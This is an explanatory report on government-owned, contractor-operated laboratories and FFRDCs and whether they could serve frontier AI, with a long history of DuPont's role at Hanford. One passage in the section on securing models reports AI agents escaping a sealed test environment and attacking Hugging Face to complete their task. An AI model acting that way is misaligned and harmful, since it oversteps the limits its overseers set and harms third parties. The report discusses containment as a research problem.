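# Government-Owned, Contractor-Operated Laboratories and FFRDCs as Models for Frontier AI

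## What contractor-operated laboratories and FFRDCs are

The United States government does some of its scientific work with its own employees and buys much of the rest from companies and universities. Since the Second World War it has also widely used an arrangement between the two, in which the government pays for a laboratory or plant and decides what it is for, and a company, university or nonprofit runs it under contract. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where physicists designed the first atomic bombs, works this way. So do the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds planetary spacecraft for NASA, and the research centres that the RAND Corporation runs for the Department of Defense (DOD). A government could also use this arrangement to direct, house or inspect work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models.

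At a *government-owned, contractor-operated* (GOCO) facility, the state owns the site and equipment, and a private or university contractor runs them and employs the staff. A *federally funded research and development center* (FFRDC) is a contractor-run research organisation with a long-term, privileged and restricted relationship to one federal agency. People confuse the terms because the best-known examples, the nuclear weapons laboratories, are both. But a plant can be a GOCO without being an FFRDC, and the government does not always own an FFRDC's site and equipment. Someone who wants a national laboratory for AI may therefore want public ownership of the computers or a trusted adviser with access to secrets, which the law treats separately.

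### Who owns the plant, and who sponsors the work

The contractor that runs a GOCO site is its *operator*. At Department of Energy (DOE) sites, which include the nuclear weapons laboratories, the operator usually works under a *management and operating contract*. DOE normally reimburses the operator's costs and pays it a *fee* on top, part of which may depend on how well the government rates its work. A GOCO site doesn't have to do research, and can instead be a plant that makes explosives or enriches uranium.

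An FFRDC is defined by its tie to a *sponsor*, the agency that funds the centre and is responsible for its overall use. The head of the sponsoring agency approves a new centre and notifies the National Science Foundation (NSF), which adds it to a master list. Marcy Gallo, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) that the NSF itself does not judge who qualifies. An FFRDC can be a separate operating unit within a larger organisation, so calling RAND "an FFRDC" is imprecise. RAND is a nonprofit that operates four of them, three for DOD and one for the Department of Homeland Security. MITRE, another nonprofit, operates six, for sponsors that range from DOD to the Treasury. On Gallo's figures, MITRE's six centres spent about $2.4 billion of federal research money in fiscal 2024 and RAND's four spent about $235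 million.

Some real bodies, placed on both axes:

| Body | Who owns the plant | Who employs the staff | FFRDC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Government | Triad National Security, LLC | Yes; DOE sponsors it |
| Y-12 National Security Complex, Tennessee | Government | A contractor | No |
| Project Air Force | Largely RAND | RAND | Yes; DOD sponsors it |
| Naval Research Laboratory | Government | Government | No |
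| A university affiliated research center | Usually the university | The university | No |
| An ordinary defence contractor | The contractor | The contractor | No |

Y-12 processes enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. It is not among the 41 centres that Gallo lists, which is consistent with the rule that an FFRDC may not manufacture in quantity unless legislation authorises it.

Official sources differ on whether government ownership is part of the definition of an FFRDC. The NSF's statistical office, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (2026), describes FFRDCs as "government-owned, contractor-operated research centers" in *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. The criteria that a federal science council issued in November 1967, which Gallo reproduces, were looser. Most or all of a centre's facilities had to be federally owned or paid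 for by the government under the contract, so a nonprofit whose offices the government funded but did not own could meet this test. The present rules contain no ownership test. They require the sponsor and the centre to agree on who owns the capital assets if the relationship ends, which would be odd if the government always owned everything. The rules are the better guide because they bind the parties. The statistical office's phrase fits the large DOE laboratories, which receive most of the money, but is a poor description of a study centre in an office building.

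### How they differ from other ways of getting research done

In a laboratory staffed by civil servants, such as the Naval Research Laboratory, the government owns the building and employs the scientists, so federal rules on pay and hiring apply to them. Many of those rules do not apply to a contractor's staff. Gallo attributes much of the contractor-run model's appeal to this difference, because officials believed during the Second World War, and many still believe, that the rigidity of the civil service makes it hard to recruit and keep technical talent.

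An ordinary contractor has the same freedom over pay but a much more limited relationship with the agency. It normally competes for its work, sees only the government data the job requires, and may sell to whomever it likes. When the contract ends, neither side has any further obligation to the other. An FFRDC gives up much of this commercial freedom in exchange for continuity and greater access.

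The type of institution most like an FFRDC is the university affiliated research center (UARC). Gallo counts 15 of them, all under DOD. Like an FFRDC, a UARC has a long-term tie to one sponsor, access to sensitive information and a duty to avoid conflicts of interest. It typically receives more than $6 million a year without competition. But a UARC must belong to a university and include education in its mission, and it has more freedom to compete for public and private research contracts. Its oversight is also lighter. The primary sponsor of a DOD FFRDC must approve all work before it goes on contract, while the military service or agency that sponsors a UARC supervises the center's contracts and policy itself. DOD created the UARC by policy, and no statute defines it. In fiscal 2023, federal obligations to individual UARCs ranged from $355,000 to $963 million.

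### The FFRDC rules

The FFRDC rules are in Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, and as of October 2026 they have two numbers. The older is section 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, which Gallo still cited in May 2026. The newer is subpart 35.4, part of a rewritten Part 35 that the FAR Council, the interagency body that writes the regulation, posted in 2025 in its *FAR Overhaul*. The council did not publish this text in the Federal Register. According to the National Law Review (2026), it took effect at each agency when that agency issued a "class deviation", a standing departure from the codified rule. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted the deviations, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

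Formal rulemaking on Part 35 began on 18 September 2026, with the second batch of proposed rules, and the public can comment until 19 October, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). Section 35.017 is therefore still the codified text, but a sponsor writing a new agreement today would most likely use subpart 35.4. The two contain nearly the same rules.

*Research and Development Contracting* (2025), a marked-up comparison hosted by the law firm Schwabe, shows some differences of wording between the two versions. The new text says a centre "must not" use its privileged position to compete with industry, whereas the old text said it was "not the Government's intent" that a centre do so. The September proposal would also change neighbouring parts of the FAR, making fixed-price contracts the default and requiring special approval for other types, as ExecutiveGov's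 *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) reports. That could complicate the cost-reimbursed contracts on which operators of government laboratories normally work, though how much would depend on the exemptions in the final rule.

An FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research need that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively, and a sponsor has to establish this before creating one. The centre receives special access to government employees, facilities, equipment and data, including data that other companies have supplied in confidence. For example, a centre that advises the Air Force on which satellite to buy may read every bidder's designs and cost figures. No bidder would tolerate that if the centre could also bid or pass the figures to a sister company.

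Most of the remaining restrictions follow from this access. The centre must operate objectively and independently in the public interest, disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor, and be free of *organizational conflicts of interest*, situations in which an organisation's other business could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. The separation of advisers from manufacturers was an issue in the Air Force's missile programme of the 1950s. The centre may not use its privileged access to compete with the private sector, and its agreement must bar it from competing with non-FFRDCs for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. It may work for agencies other than its sponsor only if the private sector cannot do the work.

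The bar on competing applies only to the centre itself. Both versions of the rules, including the older one in *Sponsoring agreements*, exempt the parent organisation and its other subsidiaries in their non-FFRDC business. Industrial firms may operate centres. Honeywell owns the company that runs Sandia National Laboratories, and Leidos, a large government contractor, owns the one that runs the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research. Both parents still bid for federal work. Selling products would therefore not by itself make an AI company ineligible. The harder condition is that the centre must be free from organizational conflicts of interest, whatever the parent is allowed to do.

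A written *sponsoring agreement* records the relationship. It must state the centre's purpose and include a plan for winding up, a method of handling any retained earnings, and rules on outside work. The sponsor decides whether to pay a fee. The agreement may run for at most five years, and the sponsor may renew it for up to five more after a review. The review covers whether the need still exists, whether someone else could now meet it, how well the centre has performed and what it costs. The head of the agency must approve the result.

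In practice, a centre is reviewed every five years and can last for decades. RAND has run Project Air Force since 1946, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. The FAR Council encourages such continuity on the grounds that it attracts good staff and lets a centre learn its sponsor's needs. Gallo cites critics, including some members of Congress, who think it shields centres from competition. Centres sometimes close or lose their FFRDC status. The one that served the federal judiciary lost that status in January 2021.

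### Present numbers and types

Gallo counts 41 FFRDCs as of February 2026, sponsored or co-sponsored by 12 agencies. DOE sponsors 16, DOD 10, the NSF five (mostly astronomical observatories), and the Department of Homeland Security three. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics puts FFRDCs' research spending in fiscal 2025 at $31.8 billion, of which the federal government supplied 98.4%. FFRDCs carried out 17% of all federally funded research and development in fiscal 2024, up from 5% in 1953.

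DOD devised, and the NSF adopted, a division into three types:

- **Research and development laboratories (26).** They develop and prototype new technology, and they include all 16 of DOE's centres.
- **Study and analysis centers (10).** Their product is independent advice on policy and strategy. All four RAND centres are of this type.
- **System engineering and integration centers (5).** These help an agency specify, choose and test complex systems that other companies build. The Aerospace Corporation's centre for DOD is one, and four of MITRE's six are others.

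Spending is very uneven across FFRDCs. Twelve centres spent more than $1 billion each in fiscal 2025, together $25.5 billion, or four-fifths of the total. Sandia spent $4.7 billion and Los Alamos $4.1 billion. In Gallo's table, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses spent $4.4 million of federal money in fiscal 2024, about a thousandth of Sandia's figure. The term "FFRDC" therefore implies almost nothing about size, and a proposal for an AI centre could mean a few dozen analysts or an institution with a budget in the billions.

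Research spending at the centres rose 0.34% between fiscal 2024 and 2025 in current dollars but fell about 2.4% after inflation. The jump the year before was partly due to a reporting change, as the Idaho National Laboratory began to count nearly all its work as research and its reported total rose by $964 million. Gallo finds that basic research fell from 38% of federally funded work at the centres in fiscal 2007 to 21% in 2024, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%.

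### What a frontier AI company has

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains very large neural networks and sells access to them. Four of its assets matter here. It trains its models on *computing clusters*, data centres with many thousands of specialised chips, which it may own or rent from a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon. Training sets the values of a vast quantity of numbers, the *model weights*, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training. The company's *methods* include its code, choice of data and training recipes, and much of this is secret. Its *staff* know a good part of those methods and can resign. A cluster is most like a wartime plant, because a government could build one, own it and hire an operator. Weights and methods fit the government-owned, contractor-operated model less easily, because a company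 that ran a government laboratory would presumably go on training commercial models with many of the same people and ideas. An FFRDC agreement would have to define who keeps the capital assets at the end, and subpart 35.4 does not specify whether model weights are capital assets.

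## Deciding whether frontier AI needs such an institution

An agency that wants an FFRDC for AI would first have to show that it needs one. The rewritten FFRDC rules, in Subpart 35.4, set ten conditions for establishing a centre. DOD contracting officers have had to use the rewritten text since 1 February 2026, under DOD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. The conditions also apply when a sponsor changes the basic purpose of an existing centre, so an agency could not avoid them by converting one. They do not apply to a GOCO plant that is not an FFRDC, though the same questions are worth asking of it.

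### What a sponsor must show

Several of the conditions are administrative, such as publishing a notice and controlling costs. Three bear directly on whether an AI centre should exist. The sponsor must verify that existing sources cannot meet the long-term need, have enough in-house expertise to judge the centre's work objectively, and define the mission clearly enough to distinguish the centre's work from that of other organisations.

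The requirements of need and expertise are in tension. An agency without enough experts to judge a centre is not allowed to sponsor one, but an agency that has them may be able to do the work itself, in which case it doesn't need the centre. Existing sponsors also have trouble judging their centres. Gallo cites a 2022 finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the DOD office in charge of the department's FFRDC programme received no yearly information on the centres' performance. In 2024 the GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security relied on incomplete user surveys to judge its own centres.

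The 1967 criteria also required a centre to receive at least 70% of its funding from the federal government, usually from one agency, according to the *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* from NCSES, the NSF's statistical office. The criteria excluded organisations that mainly did production, routine services, or routine quality control and testing. Subpart 35.4 has no 70% rule, but every large centre would easily meet that threshold, and it is still a useful measure of how far a frontier AI company is from being an FFRDC.

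### Building models

Companies already build frontier models and sell access to them, so a sponsor would have to name something that no company can or will supply. One candidate is a model for uses that companies refuse. Anthropic lost a DOD contract because it would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, as Gibbons recounts in War on the Rocks (2026). The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts have called unlawful. But the sponsor must consider all existing sources, so one company's refusal is not enough if a rival will take the contract. A model trained on nuclear weapons data might be a better candidate, though a company with cleared staff could perhaps do the work under an ordinary contract.

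Defenders of FFRDCs often cite their equipment, and even the Professional Services Council, a trade association whose members compete with the centres for federal work, granted in 2012 that they have specialised test facilities beyond those of private contractors, according to Gallo. In frontier AI, companies have both the larger facilities and the people. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye observed that the most prominent researchers had moved to a few commercial laboratories. A sponsor would have to hire some of them back just to judge whether a training run had gone well.

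The mission would also be hard to define. A centre told to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that matches people at every mental task, could justify almost any research as part of its mission. A task force that reviewed DOE's laboratories in 1995 warned against this sort of drift, saying that new problem areas "should not be a license to expand" into fields that others already served well (quoted in Gallo).

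A frontier AI company as a whole could not meet the 70% criterion, but a separate unit that worked only for the government could. Under the criterion, a centre that earned $3 from customers would need at least $7 from the government. If a laboratory had $10 billion a year in commercial revenue, the government would have to contribute about $23 billion, roughly three-quarters of what it now spends on research at all 41 FFRDCs.

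### Securing models

Protecting model weights from foreign spies is a long-term need, and the companies may not be able to meet it alone. Laye argues that Silicon Valley lacks the counterespionage background needed to compete with China, and a forecasting workshop he cites found the same gap. But the sponsor must also show that the government's own staff cannot do the job, and the intelligence agencies have worked against foreign spies for decades. There are also contractor-run centres for computer security, such as the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which MITRE runs for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. That centre spent $23.6 million of federal money on research in fiscal 2024. A new centre would have to offer something that the agencies and existing centres could not.

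An FFRDC might help with containment, which means keeping an AI system within the limits its developer sets. Neither government nor industry has long experience with this. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, inside a sealed environment. The agents found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for information that would help them finish their task. Gibbons compares containment with nuclear "surety", the practices that keep weapons safe, secure and under control, and judges that nuclear surety looks much easier. An FFRDC could research containment for decades, but it could not make a company adopt the results, because an FFRDC agreement binds only the sponsor and the centre.

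### Evaluating models

Evaluation fits the test best. Companies test their own models, but each has an interest in the result and none can demand to examine a rival's. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises DOD, concluded in 2016 that for-profit firms could supply most of the technical services once available only from FFRDCs. Gallo reports that the board still saw sound reasons to use the centres, including avoiding conflicts of interest and handling competitors' confidential information. Those reasons apply closely to AI evaluation but have little to do with training a model.

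Gallo also records the Professional Services Council's counterargument that reforms in 2009 produced a sizable number of private engineering firms free of conflicts of interest, so the government no longer needs FFRDCs for independent advice. By the same reasoning, a testing firm that took no money from AI developers could work under an ordinary contract. The firm would have less access than a centre, though a centre's access to company data extends only to the government's suppliers. An AI company that sells nothing to the government, or has not agreed to testing, would presumably have no obligation to the centre, and FFRDC status alone would not give evaluators access to its unreleased models.

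The Commerce Department also has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If CAISI could do the whole job with civil servants, an FFRDC would fail the test of need. The department could best reply, as officials did in the 1940s, that federal pay and hiring rules keep it from recruiting enough specialists. CAISI's staff would then judge the FFRDC's work, with more expertise than most agencies could offer.

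The 1967 exclusion of routine testing suggests that the mission statement should separate research from routine testing. Working out how to measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon is research, while running the same tests on every new release is closer to an inspection service. Combining them in the mission statement would invite the complaint that contractors could do the routine testing.

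### The difference in scale

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to the October count in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). All the FFRDCs together spent $31.8 billion on research in fiscal 2025, a little over 4% of that. Microsoft alone plans $170 billion, about 36 times what Sandia, the largest centre, spent. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), which adds Oracle, found that the five companies spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter. That is about $2.5 billion a day, or the FFRDCs' annual total every 13 days. The five also spent $31.8 billion more that quarter than their operations generated in cash, a figure that matches the FFRDC total by coincidence.

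The comparison is rough because the FFRDC figure covers research, much of it salaries, while the companies' figure covers buildings and equipment around the world, including some equipment that is not for AI. Much of the companies' capacity serves paying customers, so a government project that only trained models would need a fraction of it. But even a tenth of the four companies' planned spending would be more than twice the budget of the whole FFRDC system. Evaluation costs far less. The centre that studies biological threats for the Department of Homeland Security spent $50.5 million in fiscal 2024, and an AI evaluation centre could start at that size, although it would need access to computing.

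Private investment may not continue at this rate. PYMNTS Intelligence reports that 52% of the fund managers whom Bank of America surveyed in November 2026 expected at least one of the big AI infrastructure companies to announce a spending cut within six months, but none of the 180 technology executives in PYMNTS's own survey planned to reduce their AI budgets. A deep cut in infrastructure spending would strengthen the argument for public funding, since the sponsor of an FFRDC must provide reasonably continuous support.

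The weapons laboratories and frontier AI companies also have different customers. According to NCSES's *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*, federal money made up about 99% of fiscal 2025 research spending at both Los Alamos and Sandia. Nobody else could lawfully buy what the weapons laboratories design. Frontier AI companies have hundreds of millions of users, whose payments help fund the next model. An AI laboratory that served only the government would lose that income, and taxpayers would have to cover the full cost. One that also sold to the public would compete directly with private firms, which the FFRDC rules forbid.

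### Proposals for a government project

The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The Washington Times (2024) quotes its call for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, and MeriTalk reports that this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI programmes a DX rating, which requires suppliers to put those defence orders ahead of others. Both measures are ways of buying from private industry, and neither would create a government laboratory.

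Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, Futurism reports. He spoke during the dispute between Anthropic and DOD, when others in the industry were warning of nationalisation. Futurism's account gives no reasons for his view. The remark shows that the idea is respectable within the industry but offers little other support for it.

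Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, goes much further. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) reprints a column from late October that urges the government to use the Defense Production Act, the statute behind DX ratings, to take over the AI companies without paying for them. He regards the technology as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy owners, and treats control of it as a question of sovereignty. He also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports, under which regulators would block a model's release only above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He calls this permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, since a threshold for one kind of intervention does not legalise everything below it. His plan also has a legal problem, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just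 compensation for private property it takes. And a seizure would give the government the chips and the weights, but the researchers could resign.

Other proposals would give the government shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with some of them about equity stakes or profit-sharing. Adam Thierer rejects both approaches in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calling outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes "soft". He argues that markets discover which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

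Thierer's objection is strong against a state monopoly but much weaker against a centre that only evaluates models. Such a centre would sell nothing and favour no company, though its test results might influence buyers. For a centre that builds models, the rule that FFRDCs may not compete with the private sector already reflects a version of his argument.

### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of a government project cite the Manhattan Project to argue that the state should direct a technology this dangerous when a rival power is pursuing it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons accepts the comparison in part, since a handful of people decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions, much as a US president alone can order a nuclear launch. But voters choose the president, whom Congress can impeach, while AI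 executives answer to investors. She also points out that the harm from a released model comes later, through the people who use it, and that AI companies depend on wide and rapid distribution, while nuclear states try to keep every weapon in their own custody.

Her remedy is oversight and regulation of every company. If the worry is what companies release, a government laboratory would address it only if the state also absorbed or shut down the private developers, because a public project has no effect on a rival's decision to release. Moving the decision into government would not necessarily spread it among more people either, since in the nuclear precedent one person holds the authority.

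The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on whether private companies can already meet the need, which is the central question in procurement rules. In 1942 no company sold plutonium or atomic bombs, so the Army had to create the industry it needed. Today several companies sell frontier models and compete to improve them. The wartime project also had a defined product and depended on scarce physical material, which governments could track and guard. There is no agreed point at which AGI would be complete, and a thief can copy model weights without removing anything. The nuclear precedent therefore supports state involvement in security and release decisions, but it gives little reason for the state to build the models.

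Laye proposes a middle course, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the government partnership with drug companies that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. He argues that the detailed government planning and scheduling of the Manhattan and Apollo programmes would not suit a field whose talent is already in private firms. Under his plan, the government would set definitions and benchmarks, fund a few high-risk projects, coordinate computing power and protect the companies from spies. He was certain that this would produce an automated AI researcher within a year. That confidence seems misplaced, because vaccine trials provide a clear test of success, whereas the government's first task under his plan is to define what it wants.

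### An existing laboratory or a new body

If some of the work does justify a public institution, the sponsor could give it to an existing laboratory. Recht, Reinhardt and Cabana (2026), in *Debate*, disagree about whether DOE's national laboratories can take on new roles, though AI is not their subject. Cabana argues that the laboratories exist to do research too complex for a single academic grant and too risky or public-spirited for a company, and have the budgets and structure to do it. Recht and Reinhardt reply by pointing to what the laboratories do now, which they describe as curiosity-driven research much like a university's, the running of very large facilities such as supercomputers, and national security work too sensitive to do elsewhere.

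Recht and Reinhardt doubt reform for two main reasons. First, the law caps a laboratory's self-directed research at about 6% of its budget, and in 2025 this came to only about $1 billion across all the laboratories. Second, authority is divided. A laboratory director answers to the contractor, which can dismiss them, to the local DOE office that enforces the rules, and to the DOE programmes that pay for the work. A scientist who wants to start a company around their own invention needs approval at several levels. Recht and Reinhardt have a stake in the argument because they are helping to create the new institutions they favour. But their complaint about oversight has wider support. Gallo cites a 2013 joint report by three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, which found that DOE staff were second-guessing routine decisions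 by laboratory managers.

These objections matter most for building AI models, where speed and freedom to change direction are important, and less for evaluating them. The spending cap covers research that a laboratory chooses for itself, and an agency that commissioned AI tests would pay for them separately. Tests of dangerous capabilities also need two of the three things that the critics say the laboratories do, which are running supercomputers and handling secret work. A new body would first need cleared staff and secure buildings.

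Existing centres have their own constraints. DOE's laboratory facilities are 46 years old on average and near the end of their design life, according to a 2024 government report that Gallo cites. DOE also requires an in-depth review when outside work at one of its science laboratories exceeds a set share of the operating budget, which could slow a large job for the Commerce Department. Congress caps staff time at DOD's centres each year, and officials told the GAO that demand already far exceeded the cap. Congress has also barred DOD from establishing new FFRDCs in every annual defence spending law since 1993. The Commerce Department faces no such ban. It could propose a new evaluation centre or widen the purpose of the one that MITRE runs for NIST, but it would have to pass the same test of need either way.

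## Dividing ownership, cost and risk: DuPont at Hanford

A government that decided to create a public AI laboratory or plant would next have to settle who owned the site and its products, who paid, and who was responsible for accidents. The US Army faced the same questions in 1942, when it asked DuPont, one of the country's largest chemical companies, to make plutonium for atomic bombs at Hanford, in a remote part of Washington State. Hanford became a government-owned, contractor-operated plant, but an unusual one because DuPont refused to take a profit.

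### Persuading DuPont

Plutonium barely exists in nature. To make it, engineers expose uranium to neutrons in a nuclear reactor, known during the war as a "pile", and then separate the plutonium chemically. In 1942 plutonium research centred on the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, under the physicist Arthur Compton. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took over the Manhattan Project that September, concluded that only DuPont could design, build and run a full-scale plant. The company had long designed and built its own factories, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. During the First World War it had built an explosives works near Nashville, with a town for 30,000 workers.

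DuPont did not want the Hanford job. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943), which the government, the university and the company drew up to accompany the formal contract, gives the sequence of events. DuPont lent chemical engineers to Chicago in August and September 1942 without learning what they were working on, and heard about plutonium only in November. It then sent staff to Chicago for three days. They reported serious difficulties but no apparent fatal obstacle, provided that the remaining experiments went well. DuPont also suggested that the government compare plutonium with the two rival routes to a bomb before committing itself, and lent three of the five members of the committee that made the comparison.

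Groves told DuPont that the outcome of the war might depend on its answer. Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont manager who later became its president, recalled that acceptance became "a question of patriotic duty" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum). Groves wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that the directors voted without looking at the secret papers in front of them (excerpted in Isegoria's blog post *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production*, 2025). DuPont signed a preliminary contract on 21 December 1942, and the parties completed the full one nine months later.

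### The terms of the contract

The government agreed to pay all of DuPont's costs. The physicist Henry Smyth explains in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, that the government paid some costs directly and covered head-office expenses through allowances, which independent accountants audited. DuPont had to return any allowance it did not spend. A fixed price would have been a guess, because in September 1943 the world's supply of plutonium was about four-millionths of a pound and the plant was meant to produce about a pound a day. DuPont gave only rough cost estimates, on the understanding that speed, reliable production and safety came before cost. However, reimbursement gives a contractor little financial reason to economise.

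DuPont's fee was one dollar. Critics had called the company one of the "merchants of death" after the First World War, and its leaders expected the same accusation if they profited from a new weapon. Groves recalled that the contract included the dollar for purely legal reasons. The government paid it soon after Japan's defeat, before the contract's stated term had ended, and its auditors then asked for 33 cents back, according to the excerpts in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025). The arrangement protected DuPont's reputation but left the government with no meaningful fee to withhold if the work went badly.

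DuPont also asked for the fullest possible protection against losses. Groves writes that ordinary insurance could not provide it, because insurers share large risks with one another and too many people would have had to learn the secret. Even with full disclosure, nobody could have estimated how likely an accident was, how much damage it would do or how long the effects would last. Groves had in mind the workers who painted luminous watch dials during the First World War, whose radiation injuries took years to appear. The government therefore accepted responsibility for the unusual hazards. It set up a fund for smaller claims, which DuPont controlled so that money would remain available for many years, and the government approved each claim before payment. DuPont also asked for the president's confirmation, and Franklin Roosevelt initialled a letter setting out the arrangement.

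This protection was so broad that DuPont accepted no responsibility for the results of its own judgement, or for what its employees did or failed to do. The memorandum justifies this by listing the plant's dangers at length, including an explosion that could spread radioactive smoke and force the evacuation of the surrounding area. Its writers had good reason to emphasise the hazards and the company's inexperience, since they were explaining why DuPont should not pay, but the university and the government accepted their account of the risks.

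At its own request, DuPont gave the government all patent rights from the work. The company had no plans to stay in atomic weapons after the war, so it gave up little that it expected to use. The request also fits its wish to avoid appearing to profit. An AI company, by contrast, would gain knowledge at a government laboratory that was directly useful to its main business.

### Physicists and engineers

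Many of the Chicago scientists opposed bringing in an industrial firm. Compton's proposal to do so in June 1942 caused what Groves calls a near rebellion. In October several of the scientists told Groves that they could design and build the plutonium plant themselves with 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen. He thought this absurd, and the size of the construction force, which later peaked at 45,000, supports him. But Groves had chosen DuPont, so his memoir was unlikely to be generous to its opponents.

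Under the final arrangement, Chicago did the basic research and proposed the processes, and DuPont turned them into a working plant. DuPont also built a small trial plant at Clinton, Tennessee, which the university operated. It lent experienced industrial staff to both Chicago and Clinton, and some of them later ran Hanford. The trial plant came too late to guide the design of the Hanford reactors, but it helped with the chemical separation.

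According to the Department of Energy, DuPont insisted on complete control, with the Chicago laboratory in a subordinate role. Both the memorandum and Smyth describe limits on that control. The university had to review and agree to DuPont's major technical decisions before the company acted on them, and the government also approved them. The government chose the site, supplied the uranium and cut the planned number of reactors from four to three. DuPont therefore had extensive authority within limits the government set, and scientists independent of the company checked its work.

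The choice of coolant shows how the division worked. Chicago's first choice was helium. DuPont accepted this but then switched to a water-cooled design that it thought it could build, partly because high-pressure gas could leak and large blowers were hard to get quickly. That design drew heavily on a January 1943 report by a theoretical group at Chicago under the physicist Eugene Wigner.

### The extra fuel channels

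Each Hanford reactor was a large block of graphite with horizontal aluminium tubes running through it. The tubes held the uranium fuel, and cooling water flowed around the fuel. Calculations indicated that about 1,500 tubes would be enough, but DuPont's completed design had 2,004.

The first reactor, the B Reactor, started up in September 1944 with fuel in 901 tubes. After it reached a higher power, the chain reaction began to weaken. The operators withdrew the control rods, which absorb neutrons, but the decline continued and the reactor had to shut down. It later recovered and could be restarted. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as fission products decay and absorbs neutrons far more strongly than any other substance known at the time. It built up while the reactor ran, absorbing neutrons that the reaction needed, and decayed after a shutdown with a half-life of about nine hours.

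The remedy was more uranium, which supplies more neutrons. According to the Army's official history of plant operations (Manhattan District, 1946), the physicists calculated that with 901 tubes the reactor could run continuously at only about 3 megawatts. With three-quarters of the tubes loaded it would reach roughly 90 megawatts, and with all 2,004 a little over 200, close to the design figure of 250. These predictions proved accurate. The reactor reached its full rated power early in 1945, and the first Hanford plutonium went to the Army soon afterwards.

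Scientists had partly foreseen the danger, although people often tell this story as a victory of cautious engineers, who insisted on the extra tubes, over overconfident physicists. A year before the start-up, the *1943 Memorandum* warned that by-products might "poison" the reactor, and it called for spare reactivity to guard against this. Nobody knew which by-product would do it, or how strongly, and the engineers left a large margin for an effect that the scientists could not yet measure. The Manhattan District credits the extra capacity to "good judgment" without saying whose it was.

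The same caution produced equipment that Hanford never used. At one of the three reactors, DuPont built a plant to remove dissolved minerals from the cooling water. Groves recalls, in the passages in Isegoria's *All design was governed by three rules* (2025), that he approved it in a single conversation, at an estimated cost of $6 million to $10 million, and that it proved unnecessary. The official design history, also by the Manhattan District (1946), reports that units for removing gases from the water were also unnecessary. Reimbursement made these decisions easy, since DuPont did not pay for spare capacity. A company spending its own money might have built the 1,500-tube version. Judging by the physicists' figures, that reactor would still have worked, but at well under half its intended output, so the extra tubes mainly saved time.

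Despite this caution, radiation made the graphite swell, which threatened to bend the tubes and jam the control rods. The operators shut down the B Reactor in March 1946 and kept it on standby so that the three reactors would not all wear out together. The episode is good evidence for giving one organisation responsibility for making a plant work and enough money for generous margins. It is weaker evidence that the organisation must be a company, because no group of scientists built a rival plant with the same budget.

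### Changing the operator

In September 1945, weeks after the war ended, DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement. It promised to stay until 31 October 1946 at the latest, and declined the Secretary of War's request to continue. General Electric took over on 1 September 1946 under a contract that the Manhattan District describes as essentially the same type.

The change of operator went smoothly because the government already owned the plant. DuPont had 5,469 employees there on its last day, and almost all of those who remained moved to General Electric's payroll. The main exceptions were key staff who transferred elsewhere within DuPont and people with long seniority. DuPont's technical department had also kept a manual and written operating standards, so General Electric had a record of how the plant worked.

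The property records were in worse shape, and the government did not have a reliable list of the equipment it owned. A preliminary Army audit in April 1946 found the construction accounts so disordered that a full audit would have taken a team months.

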